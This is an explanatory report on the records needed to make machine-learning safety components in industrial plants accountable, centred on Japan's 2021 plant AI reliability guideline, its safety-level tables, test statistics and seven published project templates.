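# Records that make machine-learning safety components accountable to regulators, company safety departments and residents

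## What an evidence trail is and why machine learning needs one

An evidence trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct how engineers built, tested, approved and changed a technical component, and how its users operated it. Industrial firms have long kept such trails for pressure vessels, brakes and control software. They now also need them for machine-learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some ML components are safety components, meaning that they are intended to prevent or reduce danger, or that their failure endangers people or property. EU law defines the term more precisely. Examples can include a model that looks for corrosion in photographs of pipes and a camera system that stops a machine when a person comes near. An inspector cannot tell from such a component's program how it will judge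 the next photograph, so anyone who has to accept the component depends on records.

### Reconstructing a wrong judgement

*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes a chemical plant that photographs the outside of its pipes by drone. A model sorts the photographs by whether an engineer needs to inspect the pipe visually. If the model's output is "not required", nobody inspects the pipe. In this example, no second system checks the model's output, and no independent system prevents a leak. If the model passes a corroded pipe and the pipe leaks, ten records can help an investigator find out why.

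| Record | What it has to identify | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The photograph, with pipe segment, date and camera | Whether the corrosion was visible at all |
| Output | The judgement on that photograph | Whether the model missed the corrosion or somebody lost the warning |
| Model version | The exact trained model and its decision threshold | Which test report and which approval apply |
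| Training data version | The photographs the model learned from | Whether they included pipes like this one |
| Test data version | The photographs the developers held back for testing | Whether the test covered such pipes |
| Labelling rules | The instructions to the people who marked the photographs | Whether the model learned a human mistake |
| Test results | The error rates of a named model on a named test set | How many misses the developers expected |
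| Approval | Who accepted the model, for what use, on what evidence | Whether the plant kept within the permitted use |
| Later changes | Retraining, new thresholds, new cameras | Whether the approved model was still the one running |
| Operator's action | What the engineer saw, decided and did | Whether a person could have caught the error |

Identifiers link these files into a trail. The investigator can use the leaking segment's number to find the photograph, and the photograph's file name to find the model's output, which includes the model version. With the version, the investigator can find the training data, labelling rules, test results and approval.

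Suppose the photograph shows snow on the pipe. The Liaison Council warns developers that snow hides a pipe's surface and that photographs of insulated pipes show only the insulation. The investigator can now check whether the training photographs included snow, and which label the labelling rules required for a pipe that people could not see. If the required label was "no inspection required", the model reproduced an instruction that somebody wrote, perhaps years earlier. If the rules required the opposite, the investigator turns next to the test set and to whoever approved the model for winter use.

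If the plant retrained its model in March and again in June, but its operating log (the data the system records automatically while in use) leaves out the version number, the trail is missing a link. The investigator may hold both models, both test reports and both approvals, all accurate, and still not know which ones bear on the leak. Running the photograph through both models shows which one was in use only if the photograph survives and the models give different results. Pipeline regulators met the same problem with paper records. In a 2012 advisory bulletin in the Federal Register, the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) told operators that a record they cannot link to an individual pipe segment is not a complete record for that segment.

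Plants can use the trail when changing a model as well as after an accident. For a related model that predicts pipe wall thickness, the Liaison Council advises plants to keep extensive records of how developers built the model and what kinds of data they trained it on, and to consult those records before every change once the model is in operation.

### Why the code is not enough

The evidence trail for conventional safety software runs through its code. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, sets out the method in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs (IEC, 2004). For example, a sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats provides functional safety, but heat-resistant insulation does not, although it protects against the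 same hazard.

The guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis produces the requirement that when somebody lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the system must cut the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. A risk assessment then sets the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable the protective function must be, with 4 the strictest. The blade's interlock gets SIL 2. For protective functions that act only rarely, each grade corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives these ranges as one failure in 10 to one in 100 demands for SIL 1, one in 100 to one in 1,000 for SIL 2, and one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 for SIL 3.

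A reviewer can trace the blade requirement to the few lines of code that cut the power when the guard switch opens, and from there to a test in which somebody lifts the cover and times how long the blade takes to stop. The reviewer can also work back from the code and question any line that serves no requirement. These links show engineers which lines to check when a test fails, but they don't prove that the system is safe. The IEC acknowledges that such systems are usually too complex for anyone to determine every failure mode.

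The pipe model has no such path. Its requirement might be "flag every pipe that needs a visual inspection", but no line of its program mentions rust. The program multiplies pixel values by weights, which are numbers set during training, and it runs the same lines for a sound pipe and a rotten one. Cofer (2023), in a presentation for the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace, says that neither a network's layers, neurons and weights nor its individual lines of code represent design choices that can be traced to specific requirements. He adds that structural coverage, the usual measure of how much of a program the tests have run, is no longer informative because a neural network reaches 100 per cent too easily. A handful of photographs can run every line while showing almost nothing about whether the model detects corrosion.

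Aviation regulators describe the same problem. Europe's EASA notes that engineers may struggle to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, and a research plan from the US regulator, the FAA, calls low-level traceability unsuitable or unfeasible for many AI technologies. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation study, CoDANN II, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also treats the outputs as non-deterministic, but this goes too far for a model like the pipe classifier, which with fixed weights will normally give the same answer each time it is shown the same photograph. The difficulty lies with untested photographs, because no one can derive the classifier's answers to them from the requirement.

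*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) gives the most detailed account of the break. It compares learned software with the V-model, the development sequence in functional safety standards that pairs each level of specification with a level of testing. Developers of a learned component have trouble writing a complete requirement, so they cannot derive a complete set of tests from it. When an output is wrong, they can rarely find the root cause. They cannot review the inside of the model exhaustively, so they rely mostly on tests of the whole system. A programmer who edits the blade interlock can at least work out which other functions the edit affects, but nobody can trace in detail what retraining has altered, so developers must validate the whole system again after any retraining.

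Morikawa and Matsubara also rated four techniques for explaining a model's behaviour and found that each helped with only part of the problem. One of their remedies is a separate monitor outside the ML component, built to the full safety grade, which stops the system or substitutes a safe value when the component's output looks dangerous. Another is that developers should record all evidence for each step of the learning process and explain to independent authorities that they carried out the steps properly. These records form an evidence trail, which serves a purpose that tracing through the code serves for the blade.

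The standard is beginning to cover AI software. Its current edition, the second, dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third. The scope of the draft third edition, as published in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sorts AI software into three technology classes. The draft applies on its own to the first class, but applies to the second only together with extra requirements from a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The third class is mentioned only in a note on the hardware that runs it.

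### Who has to be convinced

According to the Liaison Council, a plant owner must win agreement from its own safety and environment departments and from management before it explains itself to regulators and local communities. The company, regulators and communities face different decisions, so a file that satisfies one may be useless to another.

The safety department decides whether to allow the model, on which pipes, and with what checks. It needs to know how often the model misses corrosion, under what conditions, and whether anyone inspects a pipe after the model has passed it. Without that evidence, a cautious department tends to limit the model to work that hardly matters. One plant owner told the Council's interviewers that the company would entrust only non-critical equipment to AI, and that such equipment may not need inspecting anyway.

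Regulators check whether the site or the product meets the law. In the EU, manufacturers must show that many products meet the legal requirements before selling them, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. For a camera system that stops a press, this could involve the design file, measurements of stopping time and the user instructions. Manufacturers may carry out some assessments alone. Others require a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for the task, such as the German testing company TÜV SÜD. Having to answer to an authority can also affect decisions inside a company. Another owner in the Japanese interviews, whose site holds a certification that lets it choose its own inspection methods, reported that having to justify those methods to the authorities greatly lengthened the internal decision on whether to use AI.

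Residents decide whether to trust the site, but few of them will ever open a test set. They can instead use plain answers about what the model decides, what happens when it is wrong, who checks it, and what has gone wrong so far. How useful those answers are to them probably depends on whether someone independent of the company has read the rest of the file.

### Records that exist, records that are true, and proof of safety

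On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to the utility PG&E ruptured in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and injuring 58. PG&E's drawings showed seamless steel pipe, 30 inches across, with a wall 0.375 inches thick. Federal investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board found welded pipe in the crater, some of it in pieces about four feet long, of unknown specification and possibly weaker than the steel in the drawings. In early 2011 the state's utility regulator, the CPUC, opened its own investigation into PG&E's record-keeping. It quoted the Board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, who had complained that years of decisions on inspections, operating pressures and risk plans rested on "facts that were just plain wrong". An auditor who checked only that the drawings were on file would have missed the errors in them.

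As part of the response, PHMSA published a bulletin in the Federal Register asking for records that are traceable, verifiable and complete. A traceable record links clearly to original information about the pipe, such as the mill's own papers. A verifiable record has separate documents that confirm it, such as a purchase order that agrees with a laboratory test of metal from the same segment. A complete record carries a signature, date or similar mark to show that somebody finished it, so the record of a pressure test that failed and restarted, with no conclusive result on paper, does not count. Operators whose records fall short must establish the safe pressure another way, for example by testing the pipe. A later rule, described in the Federal Register (2020), required operators of certain segments to reconfirm their pressure limits where such records were missing.

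Much of what PHMSA wrote about steel also applies to machine learning. An engineer can verify a training label that reads "no corrosion" by examining the same pipe, and can verify a logged output by rerunning the logged model on the logged photograph. Lost records are harder to replace in machine learning, though. A pipeline operator can cut a sample and test the metal. A plant that has lost the provenance of its training data (the recorded origin and history of the photographs) can retest the model but cannot reliably determine from the weights what data it was trained on.

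Even a true record may prove little. Suppose the developers test the pipe model on 300 photographs of corroded pipes and it misses none. If its real miss rate were 1 per cent, the chance of it missing none would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. The test therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate below one in 100. The developers would need about 3,000 photographs without a miss to support a rate below one in 1,000. This calculation also holds only if the test photographs resemble the ones the drone will take, and 300 pictures from a dry summer are poor evidence of how the model performs in snow. A good result would not give the model a SIL either, because the grade belongs to the whole protective function, including any critical action by a human operator.

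Somebody has to argue from the records to the conclusion. In many industries they do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practice qualifies. The developer must presume that the system is unsafe and explain why the evidence overcomes that presumption. For the pipe model, the developer might claim that it misses at most one corroded pipe in 100 on uninsulated lines in dry weather, and that engineers inspect every line once a year whatever the model reports. The developer would then have to show, from measured corrosion rates, that a pipe the model wrongly passes will hold until the yearly inspection. Critics object that safety cases can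 give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers, regulators and auditors each use a safety case, but does not list residents as users. It also identifies a weakness that conventional equipment seldom has, which is that an AI system may depend on a model that its supplier updates without telling the system's owner. The justification for a conventional system largely stays valid from the time engineers validate it until the next design change. After an unannounced model update, the safety case on file describes a model that is no longer running, and the owner may not find out unless the operating log records a version number for each output.

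## How Japan's plant guideline sets the amount of evidence

The amount of evidence a Japanese plant should keep about an ML component depends on how badly a wrong output could hurt someone and on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes turned this principle into a procedure. The procedure starts with the plant's goals for the system and ends with a checklist of more than 150 numbered entries, many of which apply only at higher risk levels.

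The Fire and Disaster Management Agency, in *On the Revision of the AI Reliability Assessment Guidelines in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), sent the guideline's second edition to prefectural and city fire authorities on 30 March 2021 as non-binding guidance. However, a 2020 notification under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act made clear that plants may use AI in legally required inspections, provided they take safety into account by consulting material such as the guideline.

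The first edition had appeared four months earlier, in November 2020. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition added answers to common questions, seven completed plant records, and an explanation of how the method fits with older risk-analysis methods. It appears to be the latest edition, and safety engineers still use it. In November 2025 KHK, Japan's Hazardous Materials Safety Techniques Association, described a study of AI that supervises customers at self-service petrol stations. The study based its severity scale on the guideline.

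### From the plant's aim to the model's errors

The plant guideline takes its structure from the 2020 first edition of what is now the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), a guideline for all industries from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). Both documents separate three layers of quality. Quality in use is what the whole system must achieve for the people who work with it. For the drone photographs of pipes, that means not overlooking any pipe that needs a visual inspection. External quality is what the system needs from the ML component's output, so the model should wrongly clear as few of those pipes as possible. Internal quality is how well developers choose the data, train and test the model, and keep it working.

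Quality in use and external quality each have two axes, called risk avoidance and performance. Risk avoidance concerns errors that can hurt people or cause serious losses, and performance concerns errors that waste time and money. The model that predicts pipe wall thickness can make both kinds of error. If it overestimates the thickness, the plant may put off a replacement until the pipe leaks, whereas an underestimate sends an engineer on an unnecessary trip. The safety department needs to see overestimates and underestimates separately, so a test report that gives only the average error is not enough.

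Plants grade performance on a scale called the AI performance level (AIPL). AIPL 2 applies when the model must meet a stated figure before the system can go into operation, or when a contract requires that figure. AIPL 1 is for targets that the plant may approach gradually, and AIPL 0 is for trials meant to find out what to measure. The Liaison Council also put demanding targets under AIPL 2 even where the vendor promises only its best effort. It left the plant owner and the vendor to set the figures.

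### Eight axes and the records they need

Internal quality has eight axes, two each for the design of the data, the data itself, the model, and the model's implementation and operation. Each axis has requirements at three levels. The table gives the main records a developer would need at each level.

| Axis | Level 1 | Added at level 2 | Added at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of requirement analysis | Main causes of poor results, such as season or plant start-up | Risk analysis of the whole system; reasons for choosing each data attribute | Fault tree or similar analysis; findings from earlier cases |
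| Coverage of problem cases | List of cases for each major risk and for combinations of risks | Pairwise combinations for the most important risks | A coverage standard justified on engineering grounds |
| Coverage of data sets | Steps taken against bias; cases with too little data | Approximate frequency of each case; checks for bias within cases | Measured indicators of coverage within each case |
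| Uniformity of data sets | Amount of data for each risky case | Amounts planned in advance from estimated frequencies | Nothing further |
| Correctness of the model | How to treat misses and false alarms, decided before validation | Evidence that labels are right; pass criteria fixed before validation | Whole-system tests on risky cases |
| Stability of the model | Techniques used against overfitting | Results on data with a little added noise | Formal guarantee for inputs close to known data |
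| Reliability of underlying software | How developers selected the software | Reliability tests; trials in a simulated operating environment | Software quality checks to SIL 1; tests in the real environment |
| Maintaining quality in operation | Plan for changes at the plant | Comparison of outputs with operating results; repeat tests before updates | Permanent monitoring arrangements; regularly updated test data |

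Overfitting means a model has learned the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Pairwise coverage means that each value of an important risk factor appears at least once with each value of every other attribute. Suppose developers describe photographs by weather, light, paint and camera distance, with three values for each. There are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen cases contain every pair. Those nine may include snow at dusk and snow on red paint but not red paint in snow at dusk. Covering every combination of three values requires at least 27 cases. At level 3, developers have to decide whether the danger justifies this stricter standard and record their reasons.

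Coverage and uniformity can conflict. If snow appears in one photograph in 100, a set of 5,000 that mirrors the plant's normal conditions has only 50 snowy photographs, which may be too few for the model to learn from. Adding more snowy photographs improves coverage but makes the set less like ordinary operation, and the model may raise more false alarms on clear days. Developers have to balance the two, and an investigator will later need the number of photographs for each case as well as the total.

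To reach a level, a developer must either meet each requirement for it or explain why the requirement does not apply. Reviewers therefore have to judge the reasons as well as the results. The template has space for each measure and its date. The Liaison Council suggests that ML quality assurance staff check the development work and keep the records, while environment and safety staff review the test results. Reviewers need not have read the guideline, so the file has to make sense without it.

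### Setting the level

Engineers first decide whether the whole safety-related system needs a SIL assessment. It normally does if functional safety standards apply to the equipment on which the plant will use the model. The Liaison Council lets engineers skip a new assessment in two cases. The first is when a recognised risk analysis has already confirmed that the plant is safe. One such analysis is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works out what would happen if flow, pressure or another condition departed from the design. The second is when an independent system of proven reliability, such as an interlock, keeps the plant safe whatever the model's output.

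For a system that needs no SIL assessment at this stage, the engineers look up the AI safety level (AISL) in a table. Its rows show how much harm a wrong output could cause, and its columns show how far people can prevent that harm.

| Possible harm from a wrong output | Output takes effect without a human check | A person confirms the model's decision | The model only supplies information to a person who decides |
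|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, many serious injuries, or direct damage of at least ¥100 million | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Injury needing medical attention, or direct damage of at least ¥10 million | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | AISL 0.2 |
| Scratches, or direct damage below ¥10 million | SIL assessment | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Scratches that people could easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
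| No injury and insignificant damage | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

The most serious kind of harm determines the row. A vendor cannot judge the harm alone, because only the plant owner knows who works near the pipe and what it carries. Engineers may consider existing safeguards when estimating the harm, but only if they can justify relying on them.

The table assumes that dangerous situations arise often and makes no allowance for rare ones, which keeps the method simple and errs on the side of caution. The petrol-station study that KHK described did account for frequency, ranking risks by both severity and past accident data. The table is less cautious about human checks. A plant gets full credit for having one regardless of how often the engineer catches the model's mistakes, so a tired inspector who approves everything counts as much as an alert one.

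If the table gives an AISL, an external safety mechanism can lower it by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. The mechanism must run continuously, and engineers must base its design on a SIL assessment. A second ML component does not qualify, because the Liaison Council doubted that several models could provide real redundancy. If the table instead requires a SIL assessment, a mechanism cannot lower that result, and the plant must either carry out the assessment or redesign the system and restart the procedure.

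In a SIL assessment, engineers determine how much of the protective function's dependability depends on the ML component. If the component's share is SIL 2 or higher, they must redesign the system. If the share is SIL 1, the component gets AISL 1. If the component needs no SIL, they return to the table and use AISL 0.2 if it again indicates a SIL assessment. The more detailed assessment can give a milder result than the table indicated because it can account for how rarely the danger arises.

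A component that meets every AISL 1 requirement must also conform to IEC 61508 before it can serve as a SIL 1 safety function.

The last step converts these grades into levels of internal quality. AISL 0.1 and AIPL 1 correspond to level 1, AISL 0.2 and AIPL 2 to level 2, and AISL 1 to level 3. If the two grades give different levels, the higher one applies, except that uniformity of data sets has separate requirements for safety and for performance. Adding a safety mechanism to get from AISL 0.2 down to 0.1 may reduce a plant's paperwork only slightly if a contract puts the model at AIPL 2, because most of the file then stays at level 2.

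### One corrosion model used in two ways

Suppose a model marks possible corrosion on drone photographs, and an engineer looks at every photograph, marked or not, before deciding which pipes to visit. Functional safety standards do not cover this equipment, so the plant can start with the table. The safety department concludes that a missed patch could lead to a small leak and an injury that needs treatment, but not to a death or a disabling injury. Since the model only supplies information, it gets AISL 0.2 and its developers need level 2 evidence.

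The plant then installs conventional thickness gauges, with simple logic that triggers an inspection whenever a reading falls below a limit, even if the model has found nothing. This arrangement can count as an external safety mechanism if it runs continuously and the engineers designed it on the basis of a SIL assessment. The model then drops to AISL 0.1, and it needs only level 1 evidence if its performance target is no stricter than AIPL 1. The developers still have to record the main risks and their steps against bias, but they no longer need pairwise coverage or tests with added noise. Because the lower evidence requirement depends on the gauges, their design and test records belong in the file.

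A year later, to save more time, the plant stops showing the engineer any photograph the model leaves unmarked. The model's weights and error rate have not changed, but an unmarked pipe now goes uninspected and nobody reviews that decision. This moves the model from the right-hand column of the table to the left-hand one, where a possible injury requires a SIL assessment. The gauges cannot lower that requirement by a step. The Liaison Council puts its own example of pipe screening in the same column for the same reason.

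If the assessment gives the model a share of SIL 1, its developers need level 3 evidence, including a formal guarantee of stability and a fault tree or similar analysis. If the share is SIL 2, the plant has to change the design, for example by bringing the engineer back. A changed setting in the viewing software triggered this assessment. A plant that records only new versions of the model would miss that change, so the log has to include changes in how people use the output.

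### How much a clean test result supports

The guideline requires sufficient testing but does not define it with a number. Basic statistics can supply one. Let p be the highest failure rate the plant will accept. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers want that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which requires

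n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 the formula gives 28.4, so the developers need 29 trials. For p = 0.01 it gives 298.1, so they need 299, and the 300 clean photographs in the earlier example were just enough. The 95 per cent confidence means that a model with a failure rate of one in 100 or worse would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 trials. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

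If there is a single miss, the developers would need 46 trials instead of 29, or 473 instead of 299, to make the same claims. They cannot remove the photograph that produced the miss and report the remaining trials as a test without failures.

Each trial is a photograph of a corroded pipe, because a miss can only happen on a corroded pipe. If 2 per cent of the plant's pipes are corroded, the developers would have to photograph about 15,000 randomly chosen pipes to find 299 corroded ones. They may prefer to look for corroded pipes in old inspection files, but then they need to show that those pipes resemble the ones the drone will photograph. Old files may over-represent severe corrosion, which is easier for people and models to spot.

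The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the developers test the model on 300 photographs, but the drone took ten of each of 30 pipes. If the model gives the same answer for every photograph of a given pipe, the test has only 30 independent trials, and a test with no misses supports a miss rate below about 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Nobody can discover this from the image files unless the record links each one to its pipe.

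It matters just as much that the test photographs represent the conditions in which the model will be used. If a model misses 1 per cent of corroded pipes in dry weather and half of them in snow, and a fifth of the corroded pipes it examines are under snow, it misses nearly 11 per cent overall. A summer test would suggest about 1 per cent. To support a separate claim of less than one miss in 100 for each of the nine pairwise cases described above, developers would need 299 photographs per case, or 2,691 in total.

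Repeated attempts can also make the calculation invalid. A model that misses exactly one corroded pipe in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through a 299-photograph test without a miss. If developers try ten such models, each on fresh photographs, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. If they reuse the same photographs and adjust the model after each miss, the final score is even weaker evidence. Under the checklist, developers manage test data separately from training data and, from level 2, set the pass criteria before validation. A reviewer should also see a dated list of every test run, including the failures.

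Records from operation can fill some of these gaps. For pipe photographs, the Liaison Council advises plants to compare the model's judgements with the results of later visual inspections. In a screening system, however, engineers inspect only the pipes that the model flags. The comparison therefore reveals false alarms, but it can reveal missed pipes only if the plant also inspects a sample of the pipes that the model cleared.

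Even that sample is easy to misread. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pipes are corroded and the model wrongly clears 100 of them. Only about 1 per cent of the cleared pipes are corroded, which looks reassuring, but the model has missed half of the corroded pipes.

The guideline allows engineers to use the failure ranges for each SIL when setting a target for the model. The two rates in the calculation above are the limits of the SIL 1 range. But the Liaison Council treats these figures only as a reference. It points out that IEC 61508 does not set an average failure probability for software, because such a target is hard to justify, and instead prescribes development techniques for each SIL. Hardware wears out in ways that engineers can describe with statistics, whereas software fails because of a flaw present from the start, and does so every time it receives the input that triggers the flaw. The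 measured failure rate therefore depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the software, so a new camera or a hard winter can change it even if the model stays the same.

### Newer guidance and the SIL 2 limit

AIST has revised the parent guideline since the Liaison Council borrowed from it. The third edition, published in Japanese in 2022 and in English in January 2023, lists five external qualities: safety, performance, fairness, privacy and security. The plant guideline lists only two. The Council left out fairness because plant models are used to assess equipment, not citizens, but it noted that fairness may matter where the data include images or conversations of employees.

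The lack of a security axis is a bigger gap for a plant. The 2021 guideline leaves cyberattacks to other documents. Its checklist recommends some protection against inputs altered to fool the model, but a plant could complete the file without examining who might tamper with the training data. AIST's third edition also has a ninth internal quality, adequacy of data, which includes the handling of outliers and unusual cases. The plant checklist spreads similar questions about outliers and wrong labels across several axes.

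International standards bodies have also been working on this problem as part of functional safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes risks and methods for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect equipment controlled by AI, and using AI to help engineers design safety functions. The plant guideline covers ML components inside safety systems and the conventional safeguards around them, but not AI as a design tool. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements.

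Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is to set requirements. In *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI says the series covers all types of AI, gives specific details on machine learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* ended on 11 April 2026.

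The strictest rule in the Japanese guideline bans giving an ML component a safety function of SIL 2 or higher. The Liaison Council based the ban on international discussions as of March 2021 and said that it would follow those discussions in later revisions. The published scopes of TR 5469 and of Part 1 of TS 22440 include AI inside safety functions and mention no maximum SIL. This does not show that specialists have agreed to lift the ban, because the detailed requirements could still rule out most uses at SIL 2.

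The number of tests needed does not by itself explain the ban. For a protective function that acts only rarely, SIL 2 begins at fewer than one failure in 100 demands, which 299 trials without a failure would support. Functions that work continuously are much harder to test. Under IEC 61508, they must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours at SIL 2. Supporting that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million hours without a failure, or some 340 years on one machine. In both cases the harder problem is showing that the test conditions match the plant's future conditions, and more trials of the same kind do not help with that.

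Some Japanese specialists have adapted the approach to other industries. In *Developing a Basic Approach to AI Quality in the Nuclear Field*, Kawai, Onodera and colleagues started from the plant guideline and worked on a different simplified assessment of risk avoidance for nuclear plants. This suggests that they found the general method useful but not the plant table as it stood. Their work does not show whether SIL 2 is the right limit.

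The ban is therefore best read as a cautious position from 2021, not as proof of what experts think now. It is also narrower than it seems, because a plant can still use ML alongside a SIL 2 function if conventional equipment performs that function on its own. For example, the model might warn of corrosion weeks ahead, while a pressure switch and a valve shut the line down when a leak begins.

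## What seven Japanese plant projects recorded, and for whom

Companies that follow the plant guideline record their decisions in a template. With the guideline's second edition, the Liaison Council published seven completed templates from real projects. The projects' models range from one that grades photographs of corrosion to one that adjusts a plant's controls by itself.

### The template and the people who complete it

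The template covers measures taken during development and has a separate part where staff record checks and updates once the system is running. The Liaison Council divides the work into 14 steps and suggests who should lead and review each one. In the table, "field staff" means operators, maintenance engineers and their managers, and "plant system staff" means the people who look after the plant's existing control systems.

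| Step | Who leads it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the system's purpose | Project planners | Field staff |
| 2. Set its functions and quality in use | Plant system staff | Project planners, field staff |
| 3. Set external quality | Plant system staff | Field manager |
| 4. List the safeguards outside the ML component | Plant system staff | Field manager, environment and safety staff |
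| 5. Set the levels of external quality | Plant system staff | Field manager |
| 6. Set the level of internal quality | ML developers | Nobody named |
| 7. Design and build the ML component | ML developers, ML quality assurance staff | Field staff, plant system staff |
| 8. Build the other parts, such as safety mechanisms | Plant system staff | Nobody named |
| 9. Test the system | System quality assurance staff | Plant system staff, environment and safety staff |
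| 10. Carry out the acceptance inspection | System quality assurance staff | Project planners, field staff |
| 11. Check quality in use during operation | System quality assurance staff | Field staff |
| 12. Check external quality during operation | System quality assurance staff | Plant system staff |
| 13. Check internal quality during operation | ML quality assurance staff | Nobody named |
| 14. Update the system | ML developers, plant system staff | Field staff |

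Management decides twice, once on whether to develop the system and once on whether to introduce it.

Environment and safety staff review only steps 4 and 9, where they see the list of safeguards and, later, the test results. They take no part in step 5, where plant system staff decide how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. The Council offers these roles as examples, so a company can add its safety department to step 5, and would have good reason to. After an update, the project returns to step 9, so the safety staff see the new test results. But a plant can change who looks at the model's output without changing the model or running a test, and the safety staff might then hear of it only if somebody reopens step 4.

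Anyone relying on a completed template should also find out which company employed the reviewer at step 7. According to the Council, the AI vendor typically employs both the people who build the ML component and the people who check its quality, while staff who check the whole system may work for the plant owner or a system vendor. Vendors led four of the seven published projects. The Council notes that quality assurance may need some independence from the developers, but it leaves how much to standards the plant already follows, such as those for functional safety.

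Numerical targets can come late in the process. At step 3, a goal such as "minimize the rate of false negatives" is enough. Plant system staff may be able to derive a tolerable rate of dangerous errors at step 5, once they know what the other safeguards do. Developers can then use results from early trials to set accuracy targets at step 7. This is realistic because nobody knows at the outset what the data will support, but it also lets developers choose a target they already know the model can reach. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the date of the target with the dates of the trials. The Council is stricter about operation and wants plants to decide during design how often they will monitor the system and what result will trigger an update.

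According to the Council's FAQ, before a company claims to have developed AI safely, it must show that other equipment or people limit how much the plant depends on the model, that the developers designed suitable processes for training and operation, and that they tested the model sufficiently. The level-setting procedure supports the first point and the checklist supports the second, but the company still has to produce test results for the third.

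A completed template also covers only part of what an investigator would need after an accident. The Japanese text of the guideline circulated by the Fire and Disaster Management Agency excludes hardware failures, software other than the ML component, and the manuals and procedures that plant staff follow. It also excludes how plants manage the changes to equipment and working methods that come with a new model. If an engineer ignored a correct warning because the shift manual was out of date, the investigator would have to look for the explanation in another file.

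### Seven projects

The guideline's drafters helped produce some of the records. According to *令和２年度新エネルギー等の保安規制高度化事業（プラントIT化促進に向けた調査）報告書* (2021), a contractor's report to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), Mitsubishi Research Institute was secretariat to the working group behind the guideline and drafted text for it. The institute also ran trials with Yokogawa Electric, Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC, helped them apply the guideline through regular meetings and e-mail, and used their comments in the second edition. Further trials took place under a government subsidy programme. *プラント保安分野ＡＩ信頼性評価ガイドライン及び活用事例集について*, by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, shows that JGC built its pipe-corrosion model with money from that programme. The records are therefore better evidence of how the drafters wanted companies to use the template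 than of what a plant would write without help.

The table below draws on the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021).

| Project | What the model produces | Who acts on it | Errors treated as a safety matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa, pipe walls | Estimated wall thickness | An engineer decides whether to measure the pipe | Estimating the wall as thicker than it is |
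| Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC | Corrosion grade for a photograph | An engineer decides whether to inspect on site | Grading a corroded part "no problem" |
| Yokogawa, catalysts | Whether a catalyst has deteriorated | An engineer plans its replacement | None |
| Chiyoda and Seibu Oil | Early signs of a fault and its location | An operator changes the operation or has equipment repaired | Classing a fault as normal |
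| JGC | Predicted corrosion rate and wall thickness | Engineers and operators respond | Estimating the wall as too thick, naming the wrong cause, warning too late |
| ENEOS and Preferred Networks | Settings for the plant | The system applies them directly | Leaving the safe range, failing to recognise unfamiliar conditions |
| Yokogawa and JSR | Suggested settings for the plant | An operator decides whether to use them | Leaving the safe range, inaccurate settings |

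Yokogawa set no safety goal for its catalyst model. The guideline allows this when engineers have confirmed, under standards such as IEC 61508, that independent systems keep the plant safe enough, and it gives equipment deterioration as an example. With those systems in place, replacing a catalyst late costs money but does not endanger anyone. A plant that later alters them would have to review the model, because they are the reason it needs no safety goal.

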